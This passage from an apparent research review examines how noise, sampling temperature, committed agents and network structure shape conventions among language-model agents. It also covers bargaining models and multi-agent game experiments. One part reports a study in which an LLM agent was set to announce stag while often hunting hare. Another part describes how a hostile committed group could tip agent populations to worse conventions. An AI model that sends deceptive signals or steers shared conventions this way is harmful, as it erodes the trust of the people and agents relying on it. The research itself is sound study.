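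Random differences might be more useful when agents have to divide an adjustment between them. Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, studied a game in which each player picks a number and the group's total has to equal a hidden target. After each round, the players learn whether the total was too high or too low, and in some games by how much. If two copies of a model learn that they are 20 short and each adds 20, they end up 20 over. If each then subtracts 20, they are 20 short again.

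Changing the temperature did little to solve this problem. Maini and colleagues varied it from 0.2 to 1.0 in groups of two or three and found broadly similar performance. Giving the members of a group different temperatures had no clear benefit either. When players knew the size of the error, DeepSeek-V3 groups averaged 8.5 rounds with a single temperature and 8.7 with mixed temperatures. Gemini 2.0 Flash groups averaged 7.2 rounds with a single temperature and 9.9 with mixed ones, but their results varied widely between sessions.

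The models already changed their answers too much. When groups knew the size of their error, model groups corrected by about 139% of it on average, while human groups corrected by about 77%. Most models also changed their numbers in nearly every round, whereas some people kept the same number throughout a game. Maini and colleagues then trained a model to keep its previous number more often. Groups that kept their numbers at an intermediate rate often solved more games, and in fewer rounds, than groups that almost always or almost never did. This game has no convention that is stable but worse for everyone, so the null result for temperature leaves open whether changing the temperature could help a group escape from one.

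### Large groups and network shape

Flint and colleagues showed that chance matters less as a group grows. Their agents also played a naming game, but received points for matching and remembered their last five interactions. The researchers extracted the model's probabilities for two competing words given every possible memory, so they could simulate large groups without querying the model at each step. They used a temperature of 0.5 throughout, but report that the findings hold at other temperatures.

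Above a certain group size, every run that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In one case with GPT-4o, groups settled on the stronger word in 63% of runs at the smallest size shown, then in 72%, 98% and 100% as the groups grew. A lucky early lead can decide the outcome in a small group, but random choices average out in a large one. Temperature can therefore change the outcome in a large group mainly by altering the agents' average behaviour.

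For one pair of words, single Llama agents with no history preferred one word, but groups of six or more tended to agree on the other. A single agent's initial preference is therefore not enough to predict which convention noise will favour, because the outcome also depends on how agents respond to mixed and uniform histories.

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, used the same probabilities to simulate networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. They started some groups in full agreement to measure how many committed agents it would take to overturn a convention. Llama groups that began with "short" abandoned it for "tall" without any committed agents, and groups on networks likewise abandoned "her" for "his". The agents' random choices were apparently enough to start the change. This comes close to the escape that stochastic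 stability describes, but both words had the same payoff, so the groups moved towards the model's preference rather than a higher payoff.

Which word won sometimes depended on the network. When any two agents could meet, GPT-4o groups agreed on "tall" in at least 99.5% of runs. On random networks where each agent had four partners, they agreed on "short" in at least 94.5%. Under the logit rule with equal thresholds, by contrast, the long-run winner is the same however the links are arranged. The comparison is not exact, because these simulations recorded the first word to win rather than the long-run winner. Still, a temperature that suits a group where any two agents can meet might favour the wrong convention on a sparse network.

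Sparse networks also slowed agreement by up to a factor of twelve, but in one case they made agreement possible. Llama groups choosing between "young" and "old" never agreed when every agent could meet every other, but always did in random networks where each agent had four partners. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the partners before every interaction, the groups again failed to agree, so agreement depended on agents meeting the same partners repeatedly.

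### Memory and the effect of a deviation

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert varied how many past interactions each agent could see. They used groups of 16 agents, each with three partners, and compared well-connected networks with networks divided into tighter clusters. The table shows how many interactions the groups took to settle.

| Interactions remembered | Well-connected networks | Clustered networks |
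|---|---|---|
| 2 | 419 | 926 |
| 10 | 615 | 190 |

The clustered groups with long memories settled quickly, but different clusters often kept different letters. Longer memory left more letters in use on both kinds of network, and on the well-connected ones it reduced the final rate of successful matches from 99.6% to 85.2%. Agents that linked separate parts of a network did worst because they received conflicting evidence about which letter to use.

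*Coordination problems on networks revisited* found that long memory has a similar effect in simpler learners. Long memory may also limit the effect of temperature, because agents with long memories are less likely to follow a partner's deviation.

### An experiment with unequal conventions

None of these studies varied the temperature in a group choosing between conventions of unequal value. An experiment that did so could start every agent at B in the matching game, with a memory full of successful matches on B and a prompt that lists all the payoffs. It would record how long the group takes to reach A at each temperature and what the agents earn on the way. Other groups would start at A, to show how much the same temperature reduces the payoffs of a group that already has the better convention and how often it causes the group to switch to B.

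The stag hunt would provide a sharper test. If temperature acts like noise in the logit rule, it should move groups from stag to hare more readily than from hare to stag. Swapping the names of the actions between runs would show whether a preference for one word explains the result instead. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten would show whether the models make fewer mistakes when each mistake reduces their payoff by more.

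Two controls would separate randomness from reasoning. The first would run the agents at the lowest temperature. If they still leave B, the cause is probably not noise but that they have worked out from the prompt that A has the higher payoff. The second would use ordinary software to replace some of the models' answers with random ones, at the same rate as the deviations seen at a given temperature. If this leads to the same outcome as that temperature, temperature works simply by adding deviations. If not, temperature also changes how the models respond to one another.

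For models that answer without reasoning first, the experiment could take little compute. An agent that chooses between two actions and remembers up to five interactions has only 1,365 possible memories. Temperature does not change the scores the model assigns to each action, so a researcher could extract them once for each memory and calculate the choice probabilities at every temperature. Simulations with groups of 11, 101 or 10,000 agents could then show whether the time to escape a convention grows with group size as the theory predicts. Models that reason before answering would need live runs, because temperature also changes the reasoning that leads to their choice.

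## Random deviation by many agents compared with planned deviation by a few

When agents deviate at random and independently, a group leaves a convention only if enough of them happen to deviate in the same period, which can take a very long time. A few agents with a plan can deviate together whenever they choose, so the group can switch after a single period of mismatches. But someone has to decide which convention those few agents should aim for.

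In the matching game, the group of 11 leaves B once five agents play A in the same period. At a deviation rate of 5%, this takes 8,900 periods on average, and deviations during that time reduce the group's total payoff by about 18,000.

Five agents that agree to play A reach the threshold immediately. For one period, each of them gets 1.2 on average and each of the other six gets 1, so the group's total payoff is 10 lower than the 22 it would get at B. In the next period everyone plays A and the total is 33, which more than makes up for the loss.

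Planned and random deviations can also work together. Suppose that some agents are committed to A, meaning that they play it whatever the others do, while the rest still deviate 5% of the time. Each committed agent then replaces one chance deviation:

| Committed agents | Chance deviations still needed | Average wait in periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8,900 |
| 1 | 4 | 970 |
| 2 | 3 | 120 |
| 3 | 2 | 17 |
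| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | None |

A group of 101 needs 41 planners, but without them it would wait about 10²⁶ periods.

Agents who plan can also reach a convention that rare mistakes select against. In the stag hunt, seven of 11 hare hunters can bring the whole group to stag by switching together. Each of the seven gets 1.8 in the first period, up from 1.5. The four who still hunt hare get 1.85, so nobody loses even for one period.

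### Noisy bots in human groups

In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) tested whether a few randomly behaving programs could help people solve a coordination problem. They recruited 4,000 people online and ran 230 sessions on networks of 20 positions, some with many more neighbours than others. Each player chose one of three colours, and the group's goal was for no two neighbours to have the same colour. Players saw only their neighbours' colours. They had five minutes and earned more the sooner the whole network was free of conflicts.

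In most sessions, bots took three of the 20 positions without the players' knowledge. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot chose the colour least common among its neighbours. Some bots instead picked one of the three colours at random 10% or 30% of the time. The table shows the share of networks that groups solved and the median time they took, counting an unsolved network as 300 seconds.

| Position of the bots | No noise | 10% noise | 30% noise |
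|---|---|---|---|
| Most neighbours | 60%, 171 s | 85%, 103 s | 50%, 298 s |
| Chosen at random | 45%, 300 s | 55%, 269 s | 50%, 297 s |
| Fewest neighbours | 50%, 267 s | 65%, 159 s | 70%, 71 s |

People without bots solved 67% of their networks, with a median time of 232 seconds. Only the bots with 10% noise and the most neighbours made a statistically significant difference, reducing the median time by 55.6%. In seven of the nine conditions, groups with bots solved fewer networks than people alone.

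The evidence for the successful condition is moderate. Each condition had only 20 sessions, and the p-value of 0.015 would not be significant after a strict correction for nine comparisons, although a joint test of all the conditions also showed a difference. Groups whose bots had 30% noise and the fewest neighbours had an even lower median time, but they left six of 20 networks unsolved, compared with three in the successful condition.

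Noise helped because groups got stuck in local deadlocks. A player may have the colour that is rarest among its neighbours and still share it with one of them. No single change then reduces the number of conflicts, so someone has to accept an extra conflict for a while. Well-connected bots without noise reduced the number of conflicts but made the deadlocks last longer, because the people also became less random. Bots with 30% noise shortened the deadlocks but caused more conflicts overall, and even players with few neighbours acted more erratically.

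With 10% noise, well-connected bots reduced the number of conflicts and shortened deadlocks. Well-connected people began to act more randomly and poorly connected people more steadily, so deadlocks shortened even between people who had no link to a bot. The benefit was largest in networks with few solutions. In a further experiment, 340 people knew which of their neighbours were bots, and Shirado and Christakis found no significant difference in solution times.

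The researchers also tested a plan in 20 sessions, fixing the colours of the three best-connected positions to match a known solution. Groups solved 90% of these networks in a median of 133 seconds, which did not differ significantly from the result with 10% noise. The plan worked only because the researchers had solved the network in advance. In simulations reported in the paper's supplementary information, fixing three colours at random made the network unsolvable 62% of the time. The noisy bots did about as well using only information about their neighbours.

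### From differing to matching

*A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a review, suggests that simple random bots may help wherever a group could get stuck at a poor equilibrium. The colouring experiment does not support a conclusion that broad. Groups in that experiment got stuck on local conflicts, which one or two deviations may resolve. In the matching game, agents at convention B have no conflicts, and fewer than five deviations change nothing. If three of the 11 agents were noisy bots and the rest always played best responses, the group would never leave B, however noisy the bots were. The colouring sessions also ended as soon as a group found a solution, so they do not show how often the same noise would have undone it.

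The colouring problem is closer to a network split between two equally good conventions. In *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents*, Jones, Pauls and Fu (2021) simulated agents choosing between two colours on networks with two sides, where links run only from one side to the other. Swapping the colour names on one side turns this task into a matching game, because neighbours that differed now match.

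The smallest trap found has six agents. Two linked agents in the middle each have two other neighbours, and each half of the network has settled on a different colour as its convention. Each middle agent matches two of its three neighbours, so neither wants to switch. Agents without noise ended up in this trap with probability 29/120 when their starting colours were random.

Randomness helped on small networks with few links, where it worked best when many agents each acted randomly a small share of the time. It was a hindrance on densely linked networks. On networks of 500 agents averaging two links each, Jones and colleagues found no good setting for agents that acted randomly whether or not they had a conflict.

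Language models can also get stuck in such local conflicts. Wang (2026), in *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, placed 81 agents on a triangular grid and asked them to choose among three roles so that no two neighbours had the same one. Each agent could roll a die with weights it chose. Wang offered the die because raising the sampling temperature changes the wording of models' answers but not how often they choose a worse option.

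After 40 rounds, agents running GPT-6.2 Astra, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B were stuck with 17 to 22 conflicts. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 removed all conflicts in 22 rounds from one starting arrangement and in 34 from another. They sometimes used the die to accept an extra conflict, but never rolled it when they had no conflict, so the noise stopped once they reached a solution and did not keep disrupting it. The same approach would not help agents leave convention B, because agents that all match have no conflicts and so would never roll the die.

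In another task, Wang had 12 agents travel in opposite directions along three lanes. Claude's agents sorted themselves into one-way lanes without a die. When they used one, they took 72 rounds instead of 49 from one starting arrangement, and 76 instead of 62 from the other. These are single runs, but they suggest that noise can slow agents down when they have no trap to escape.

### Committed minorities among language models

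Experiments with committed agents are closer to the matching game, because the other agents are trying to match. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) used a naming game in which agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Each agent remembered its last five interactions. Once a group had settled on one of two names, they added agents that always used the other.

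The group switched to the new name when the share of agents committed to it reached a critical level. Below that level, the group settled into a mixture of names. The critical level was about 25% in similar experiments with people, and is between 10% and 40% in theoretical models. Ashery and colleagues found levels as low as 2% in groups running Llama 3 and as high as 67% in groups running Llama 2. Groups running Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker of two names without any committed agents.

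Both names earned the same points, so an agent responding to the group's average behaviour should switch when more than half the others use the new name. Chance and short memories can lower the critical share, but they do not explain why it differed between two equally good names. It differed because of the models' own tendencies. A committed group needs few members if it promotes the name that the model's groups tend to settle on, and many if it promotes the other.

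Later measurements found conventions that committed agents could not overturn. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested groups of 24 agents running small open-weight models. Of the nine models that formed a convention and were tested with agents committed to another name, two switched when those agents made up 20% of the group, two at 30% and three at 40%. In the other two, the convention held at every share tested, up to 40%.

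Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, calculated the critical share of committed agents in large populations for every pair of words in several sets. In one DeepSeek population, 3% of agents could replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. Some words were replaced without any committed agents, and others could not be replaced by a particular rival at any committed share.

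The position of the committed agents also matters. On networks where some agents have far more partners than others, Passaro and colleagues found a median critical share of 3% when the committed agents had the most partners, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest. In the colouring experiment, well-connected positions also worked best for the bots with 10% noise.

Even fewer committed agents may be enough if they move around. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated agents that copy the majority of their neighbours. About 25% had to be committed if they stayed in place, but roughly a tenth of that share was enough if they occasionally swapped places with a neighbour. Doubling the committed share reduced the time to full adoption by about two thirds, while longer memories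 increased it.

None of these studies gave one convention a higher payoff than another. They show how committed agents can change a convention, but not how much easier the change becomes when everyone would benefit.

### Temporary commitment

In the group of 11, the five planners need to commit to playing A for only one period, because the others respond only to the previous period. Once the group has passed the threshold, playing A is the planners' best response too.

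If the other agents have long memories, the planners have to deviate for longer. Suppose all 11 agents have played B for 100 periods and respond to average play over all past periods. Five planners must then play A for 734 periods before the others follow, at a total loss to the group of 7,340. With eight planners, the switch takes only 123 periods and the total loss falls to 492.

Flint and colleagues tested temporary commitment in language-model populations choosing among three conventions. In 66% to 84% of cases, depending on the model, the researchers could shorten the period of commitment and the population would still reach the intended convention. In 3% to 13% of cases, however, stopping too early allowed a convention that was neither the old one nor the intended one to take over. This cannot happen with only two conventions, where the main risk of stopping early is a return to the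 old one.

### Combining commitment with noise

Noise also reduces the number of committed agents needed in a large population. Suppose that a share c of the agents is committed to A and the rest follow the logit rule. The share playing A, x, then settles where

x = c + (1 − c) × (chance that the logit rule picks A when a share x plays A).

When c is small, this equation has a solution near B, where the population can get stuck. Above a critical value of c, that solution disappears and the population moves to A. The same calculation applies to agents committed to B in a population that starts at A. For a large well-mixed population playing the matching game, the critical shares are:

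| Noise level | Committed to A, to move the population from B | Committed to B, to move the population from A |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 22% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 33% |
| 0.7 | 1% | 26% |

At a noise level of 0.5, a large population without committed agents stays near B, with only about 2% playing A. If a tenth of the agents commit to A, the population moves to A, and the other agents deviate from it only about 0.2% of the time. Combining noise with a committed group therefore takes much less noise than random deviation alone and a much smaller committed group than planned deviation alone.

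### Choosing the target

The result of a planned deviation depends on which convention the planners choose. The payoffs in the matching game make the choice obvious, but companies that run different agents may not know one another's payoffs or may prefer different conventions. If the planners choose wrongly, they can move everyone to a worse convention, and agents that always play best responses will then stay there.

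Independent noise does not require anyone to choose a convention, but under the logit rule it favours hare in the stag hunt. Planners who know the payoffs can aim for stag instead. They can also leave the other agents' noise at zero, so that the group stays at stag once it gets there.

A hostile group can use planned deviation to replace a good convention with a bad one. Flint and colleagues found that a convention can resist one alternative and still be vulnerable to another, or to a series of smaller changes. Testing only direct replacement by one rival may therefore underestimate the danger. Passaro and colleagues found that, for most models, conventions were easier to overturn in populations on networks than in populations where any agent could meet any other. Tests that let any agent meet any other can therefore also make a convention look safer than it is.

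Adding noise to help a population escape an inefficient convention also makes it more vulnerable to a committed group. In the matching game, raising the noise level from near zero to 0.5 reduces the share of committed agents needed to overturn convention A from 60% to 33%. The stag hunt is more fragile. At a noise level of 0.25, agents committed to hare can overturn the stag convention if they make up just over 9% of the population, while restoring it would take about 33% committed to stag.

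## Randomisation in negotiation between AI agents

When companies negotiate through AI agents, both sides usually want a deal but disagree about its terms. Two possible conventions then favour different sides, so neither is inefficient. Random deviations can still move the agents from one convention to the other, but this changes who gets the better terms. Each side therefore has a reason to care which of them deviates.

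Game theorists call the simplest case the battle of the sexes. Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent each propose one of two standard contracts, and they have a deal only if they propose the same one. With the payoffs that Leonardos and Piliouras use, the outcomes are:

| Proposals | Buyer's agent gets | Seller's agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both propose the buyer's terms | 1.5 | 1 |
| Both propose the seller's terms | 1 | 2 |
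| They propose different terms | 0 | 0 |

Both agreements are strict equilibria. The buyer's agent does best by proposing the buyer's terms if the seller's agent proposes them more than 40% of the time. Accepting the buyer's terms is best for the seller's agent only if the buyer's agent proposes them more than two thirds of the time.

When the two agents' payoffs differ, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the agents' losses from leaving it. The product is 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 for the buyer's terms and 1 × 2 = 2 for the seller's, so the seller's terms are risk-dominant. Leonardos and Piliouras note that risk dominance is less convincing here than in a symmetric game. A buyer's agent that thinks both proposals equally likely would still choose its own terms, because their expected payoff is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for the seller's terms.

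### Young's bargaining model

Most negotiations allow many possible divisions, not just two. *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining* (Young, 1993) applies stochastic stability to such a case. Agents from two populations, such as buyers' agents and sellers' agents, meet in pairs to divide a surplus, here 100 units. Each agent demands an amount. If the two demands total 100 or less, each agent gets what it demanded, and otherwise both get nothing. Agents usually play a best response to a sample of past demands, but occasionally demand a random amount.

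Any division that uses up the whole surplus can be a convention. If the surplus is 100 and sellers' agents always ask for 50, a buyer's agent that asks for 51 gets nothing, and one that asks for 49 gets one unit less than it could have.

Hwang and Rey-Bellet recount that rare mistakes in this model select a division near the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal. The gains are measured in payoff instead of money, so attitudes to risk affect which division this is.

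Suppose a buyer's agent values money in proportion to the amount, while a seller's agent is risk-averse and its payoff is the square root of its share of the surplus. At a 50:50 division, let a share p of the buyers' agents start demanding 51. A seller's agent that still asks for 50 gets a payoff of √0.50 with probability 1 − p. If it asks for 49, it gets √0.49 for certain, which is better once p exceeds about 1%. If sellers' agents demand 51 instead, a buyer's agent concedes only when more than 2% of them do so. The same calculation for other divisions gives:

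| Buyer's share : seller's share | Buyers' agents that must demand one more unit | Sellers' agents that must demand one more unit |
|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 60:40 | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| 67:33 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 80:20 | 2.5% | 1.3% |

The smaller number in each row determines how easily mistakes can dislodge that division. This number is largest at 67:33, so that division is the hardest to dislodge and is stochastically stable. The 67:33 division is also the Nash bargaining solution to the nearest unit, because the product of the two payoffs is highest when the buyer gets two thirds. The risk-averse side gets less because it concedes sooner when a deal might fail.

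This result applies only to large populations. With only 11 agents on each side, a single agent makes up 9% of its population. One mistake can then dislodge any division in the table, so the number of mistakes needed no longer favours 67:33.

The division also depends on the bargaining procedure. In later work, Young studied agents who must name exactly the same contract to get anything, as in the marriage example. According to Hwang and Rey-Bellet, rare mistakes then select a division near the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. In the example with the risk-averse seller, that division would be about 62:38.

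### Costly mistakes and deviations in one's own favour

In Young's model, excessive demands are the mistakes that matter. Mistaken concessions have almost no effect, because a partner takes advantage of them only when nearly everyone makes them. If the convention were a 50–50 split, a buyer's agent would raise its demand to 51 only if more than 98% of sellers' agents asked for 49.

Suresh Naidu, Sung-Ha Hwang and Samuel Bowles studied agents that deviate only towards conventions they would prefer. Hwang and Rey-Bellet report that rare deviations still select the Nash bargaining solution if all the permitted deviations are equally likely. This makes sense because the restriction removes only mistaken concessions, which did not affect which convention was selected.

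Mistaken concessions matter under the logit rule. An agent that demands too much loses its whole share if the deal fails, while one that demands a unit too little loses only that unit, so small concessions become far more common than excessive demands. Hwang and Rey-Bellet measure the difficulty of a change by multiplying the share of agents that must deviate by the payoff each deviator loses. They prove that the ordinary logit rule also selects the Nash bargaining solution as the possible divisions become finer.

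The answer changes only when agents follow the logit rule and also deviate only in their own favour. Let x be the buyer's payoff, f(x) the highest payoff the seller can get alongside it, and −f′(x) the rate at which the seller loses as the buyer gains. The two conditions are:

- Nash bargaining solution: f(x)/x = −f′(x)
- Logit rule with self-favouring deviations: (f(x)/x)² = −f′(x)

The ratio is squared because each side's payoff now counts twice. A buyer's agent with a large share is less willing to risk it by demanding more, and its partners, who have small shares, are less willing to concede. In the example, f(x) is √(1 − x), and the second condition gives a division of about 65:35 instead of 67:33. Hwang and Rey-Bellet proved that, unless the solutions coincide, the new division lies between the Nash bargaining solution and the equal-payoff division, which is 62:38 here.

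They attribute the difference to who causes each change. Under the ordinary logit rule, the easiest change from 65:35 is for sellers' agents to concede another unit by mistake. If agents deviate only in their own favour, sellers' agents no longer make this mistake, and the sellers keep a little more.

There is some evidence that people deviate more often towards the action they prefer. In Lim and Neary's experiment, as Hwang and Rey-Bellet report it, people departed from the best response 20.85% of the time when that was their less preferred action, but only 2.25% when it was their preferred one.

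A drawback of the new solution is that it depends on the scale each company uses to measure payoffs. Doubling all the sellers' payoffs doesn't affect the Nash bargaining solution, but it cuts the sellers' share in the self-favouring logit division from 35% to about 26%. The share falls because doubling payoffs has the same effect on behaviour as halving the noise level, so the sellers' agents risk high demands less often. If agents behave like this, a company can get better terms by making its own agents noisier, although more of their deals will fail.

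In the battle of the sexes, all these rules select the seller's terms in large populations. When all mistakes are equally likely, deviations by a third of the buyers' agents can dislodge the buyer's terms, but dislodging the seller's terms takes deviations by at least 40% of the sellers' agents. With self-favouring deviations, the thresholds are 60% for the buyer's terms and 67% for the seller's. Weighting each mistake by its loss changes the numbers, but the seller's terms are still selected.

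### Who explores, and when

Learning agents can reach either contract, depending on how they explore. When the agents' interests are aligned, enough exploration by either one leads both to the risk-dominant convention. But in the battle of the sexes, Leonardos and Piliouras found that the result depends on who explores, when and how much.

In one pair of simulations, the first agent's exploration rose to a peak and then fell to zero. The two agents ended at one contract when the second followed the same kind of schedule, and at the other when it started with high exploration and steadily reduced it.

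A calculation with only one explorer shows how this can happen. Suppose the agents start at the buyer's terms, the buyer's agent explores by the logit rule, and the seller's agent plays best responses. At a noise level of about 2.2, the buyer's agent proposes its own terms less than two thirds of the time. The seller's agent then switches to the seller's terms, and both agents stay there when exploration ends. If the seller's agent explores instead, the agents stay at the buyer's terms, because even when the seller's agent chooses completely at random, it proposes those terms half the time, which is enough for the buyer's agent to keep proposing them.

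The same pattern holds with the roles reversed when the agents start at the seller's terms. Exploration by the buyer's agent never moves them off those terms, but exploration by the seller's agent does once its noise level exceeds about 4.9. An agent that explores alone can therefore only move the pair away from the contract it prefers, because a partner facing random proposals responds with the contract that the partner prefers.

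If both agents explore heavily, the one that stops first gets its preferred terms. While both choose nearly at random, each agent's best response is to choose the terms it prefers. If the buyer's agent stops exploring at that point, it proposes the buyer's terms every time, and the seller's agent learns to accept them. If both agents reduce their exploration together from the same high level, they settle on the seller's terms.

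Leonardos and Piliouras attribute this to where the noisy equilibria lie. In the stag hunt, a gap separates the equilibria near stag from those near hare. In the battle of the sexes, some equilibria also lie in between, where each agent slightly favours its own contract. The boundary between the two conventions' basins of attraction passes through this middle region, so a small difference in timing there can determine which contract the agents reach.

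### Who bears the cost of exploring

These incentives can prevent agents from leaving a convention that both dislike. Suppose the buyer's and seller's agents currently use an outdated third contract that gives each of them 0.5, less than either would get from the other two contracts. If the buyer's agent proposes all three equally often, the seller's agent's best response is the seller's terms, so the pair settles on those and the buyer's agent gets 1. If the seller's agent explores instead, the pair settles on the buyer's terms and the buyer's agent gets 1.5.

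Each agent would rather explore than stay at 0.5, but each gains more if the other explores, so both may wait. The explorer also loses some deals during the search.

An agent can improve its position by deviating only towards the contract it prefers. If the buyer's agent proposes the buyer's terms more than a third of the time and the old contract otherwise, the seller's agent's best response is to accept the buyer's terms. The buyer's agent then gets the 1.5. But the seller's agent can use the same tactic, and if both do, they will often propose different contracts and get nothing.

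Random concessions can also be exploited. Suppose an agent normally offers 50 of the 100 units but has a 10% chance of offering 60 in each round. If each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 1%, a counterpart that refuses every offer of 50 and waits for 60 can expect about 54.5. Waiting is worthwhile as long as each round reduces the value by less than about 2%. Waiting for 60 would delay the deal by ten rounds on average, even though the concessions were meant to help the agents reach one.

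The agent can avoid this by drawing its offer once, at the start of the negotiation, and keeping to it. A counterpart that sees an offer of 50 then gains nothing by waiting. Over many negotiations, the agent would give up an average of one unit per deal through its random concessions.

In a stag hunt, exploiting others' trust may not benefit the exploiter. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) had groups of four language models play a stag hunt at a sampling temperature of zero. Each agent got 10 if all four hunted stag, and a hare hunter always got 3. Before each round, every agent broadcast one word. In one version, the researchers made one agent always announce stag but hunt hare half the time.

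The deceptive agent averaged 2.64 a round and the others 2.37, a gap well within the margins of error. Members of groups without a deceptive agent averaged 8.0. Including one reduced the share of rounds in which all four hunted stag from 77% to 12%, although the deceptive agent was willing to hunt stag about half the time. The others had become less willing to trust its announcements, so its deviations also left it much worse off than it would have been in an honest group.

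### Randomising until agents match

In a 1990 model of repeated coordination by the economists Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller, two players want to choose the same option but have no shared names for the options. With two options, each player picks one at random in every round until they match, and both then repeat the action that worked. They have a 50% chance of matching in each round, so the first match takes two rounds on average. With three options they can match sooner on average, because if they mismatch in the first round, both can choose the option that neither has tried.

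Like the die in Wang's colouring experiment, this use of chance causes no lasting loss, but it cannot move agents off the outdated contract, because they already match on it.

Agents that prefer different contracts have an incentive to cheat by not randomising. If both randomise equally in the battle of the sexes, their first match is equally likely to be on either contract. But if only the seller's agent randomises and the buyer's agent always proposes the buyer's terms, the first match still takes two rounds on average and is always on the contract that pays the buyer's agent 1.5. If both agents always propose their own side's terms, they never match.

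As with the two diners who preferred different restaurants, there is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both agents keep randomising. The buyer's agent proposes its own terms two thirds of the time, and the seller's agent proposes its own 60% of the time. Their proposals match in only 47% of rounds. The average payoffs are 0.6 for the buyer's agent and about 0.67 for the seller's, so each would do better if they always settled on the other's terms, which would give it 1.

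### A coin that both agents can see

A shared coin avoids these failures, as it did for the diners. With a fair coin, the buyer's agent averages 1.25 and the seller's agent 1.5, about twice what they get in the mixed equilibrium. Neither gains by ignoring the coin while the other follows it, because they would then reach no deal.

The agents can also use a biased coin. If it selects the buyer's terms two thirds of the time, each agent averages about 1.33. They would still have to bargain over the odds, but only once for all their future deals. If the agents deal with each other often, alternating between the contracts would give the same averages as a fair coin without randomness.

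A signal is useful only if each agent expects the others to act on it. El Mir and colleagues found that agents can lose this confidence even when most of the messages they see are friendly. In another version of their stag hunt, the agents formed a ring and each saw the messages of only two of the other three. All four hunted stag in 5% of rounds when they were told about this restriction, and in every round when they were not. The agents who were not told about the restriction were also not told the number of players, which may explain part of the difference. Still, agents that negotiate for different companies may need assurance that everyone sees the same signal.

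### Can language models break ties?

Copies of one language model tend to match each other easily but have trouble acting differently from one another, which matters when they must share a limited resource. In the El Farol bar problem, each agent decides whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't too full. If all the agents reason in the same way, they all go or all stay at home.

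In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had groups of three or four language models decide each round, without communicating, whether to go to a bar with room for only one or two of them. An agent earned a point for going when there was enough room or for staying away when the bar was overcrowded, and lost a point otherwise. The bar was overcrowded in 53.8% of rounds with smaller models and in 72.5% with larger ones.

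Mori and Johnson compared these rates with a simple rule under which each agent independently goes with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. With three agents and one place, each would go a third of the time, and the bar would be overcrowded in 25.9% of rounds. With four agents and two places, it would be overcrowded in 31.25%. The models therefore did considerably worse than this random rule.

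However, the random rule is a harsh benchmark, because the researchers asked the models to maximise their own points, which the rule does not do. In the symmetric equilibrium for three agents and one place, each agent goes half the time and the bar is overcrowded in 50% of rounds. With four agents and two places, it is overcrowded in about 57%. The smaller models came close to these rates, so their overcrowding may partly reflect the scoring. The larger models did worse even by this standard, although Mori and Johnson caution that their comparison of model sizes did not control for every other difference between runs.

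The battle of the sexes needs the opposite kind of tie-breaking, since the agents have to choose the same action. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026), two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B played it for at least 200 rounds without communicating. In 20 separate games, the copies chose the same action in every round from 190 to 200, whether they chose directly, predicted the other's move first, or inferred the other's strategy and simulated possible responses.

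This suggests that such agents may not need added randomness to settle on a contract. But the prompts gave both copies the same list of possible strategies, which could have helped them converge. Agents built on different models may find it harder to converge. Matching in the late rounds also doesn't show how long the copies took to agree or whether they shared the benefits fairly.

### Random errors in repeated dealings

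Agents that deal with each other repeatedly may mistake a random deviation for an attempt to exploit them. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) examined this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*. They asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, then turned these into computer programs that played matches of 1,000 rounds. In some matches, each action had a 10% chance of being replaced by its opposite, so about 19% of rounds contained at least one error.

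The researchers then simulated populations of 12 agents in which more successful kinds of strategy gradually replaced less successful ones. The table shows how often aggressive strategies took over the whole population under two of the three prompting methods.

| Model and prompt | A third aggressive at the start: no errors | With errors | Two thirds aggressive at the start: no errors | With errors |
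|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, basic prompt | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| ChatGPT-4o, after criticising its own strategy | 19% | 28% | 49% | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, basic prompt | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, after criticising its own strategy | 16% | 37% | 50% | 60% |

Errors helped the aggressive strategies in every comparison here except one. Each figure comes from 100 simulations, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors conceal aggression. When errors are possible, a partner's sudden defection might be an accident rather than an attempt to gain an advantage, so the case for retaliation is weaker.

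Errors also harmed cooperative agents directly, cutting the average payoff from 2.99 to 2.07 a round when Claude's cooperative strategies from the basic prompt played one another. Errors reduced the disadvantage of aggressive strategies, but these strategies still usually took over less often than their starting share of a third or two thirds would predict.

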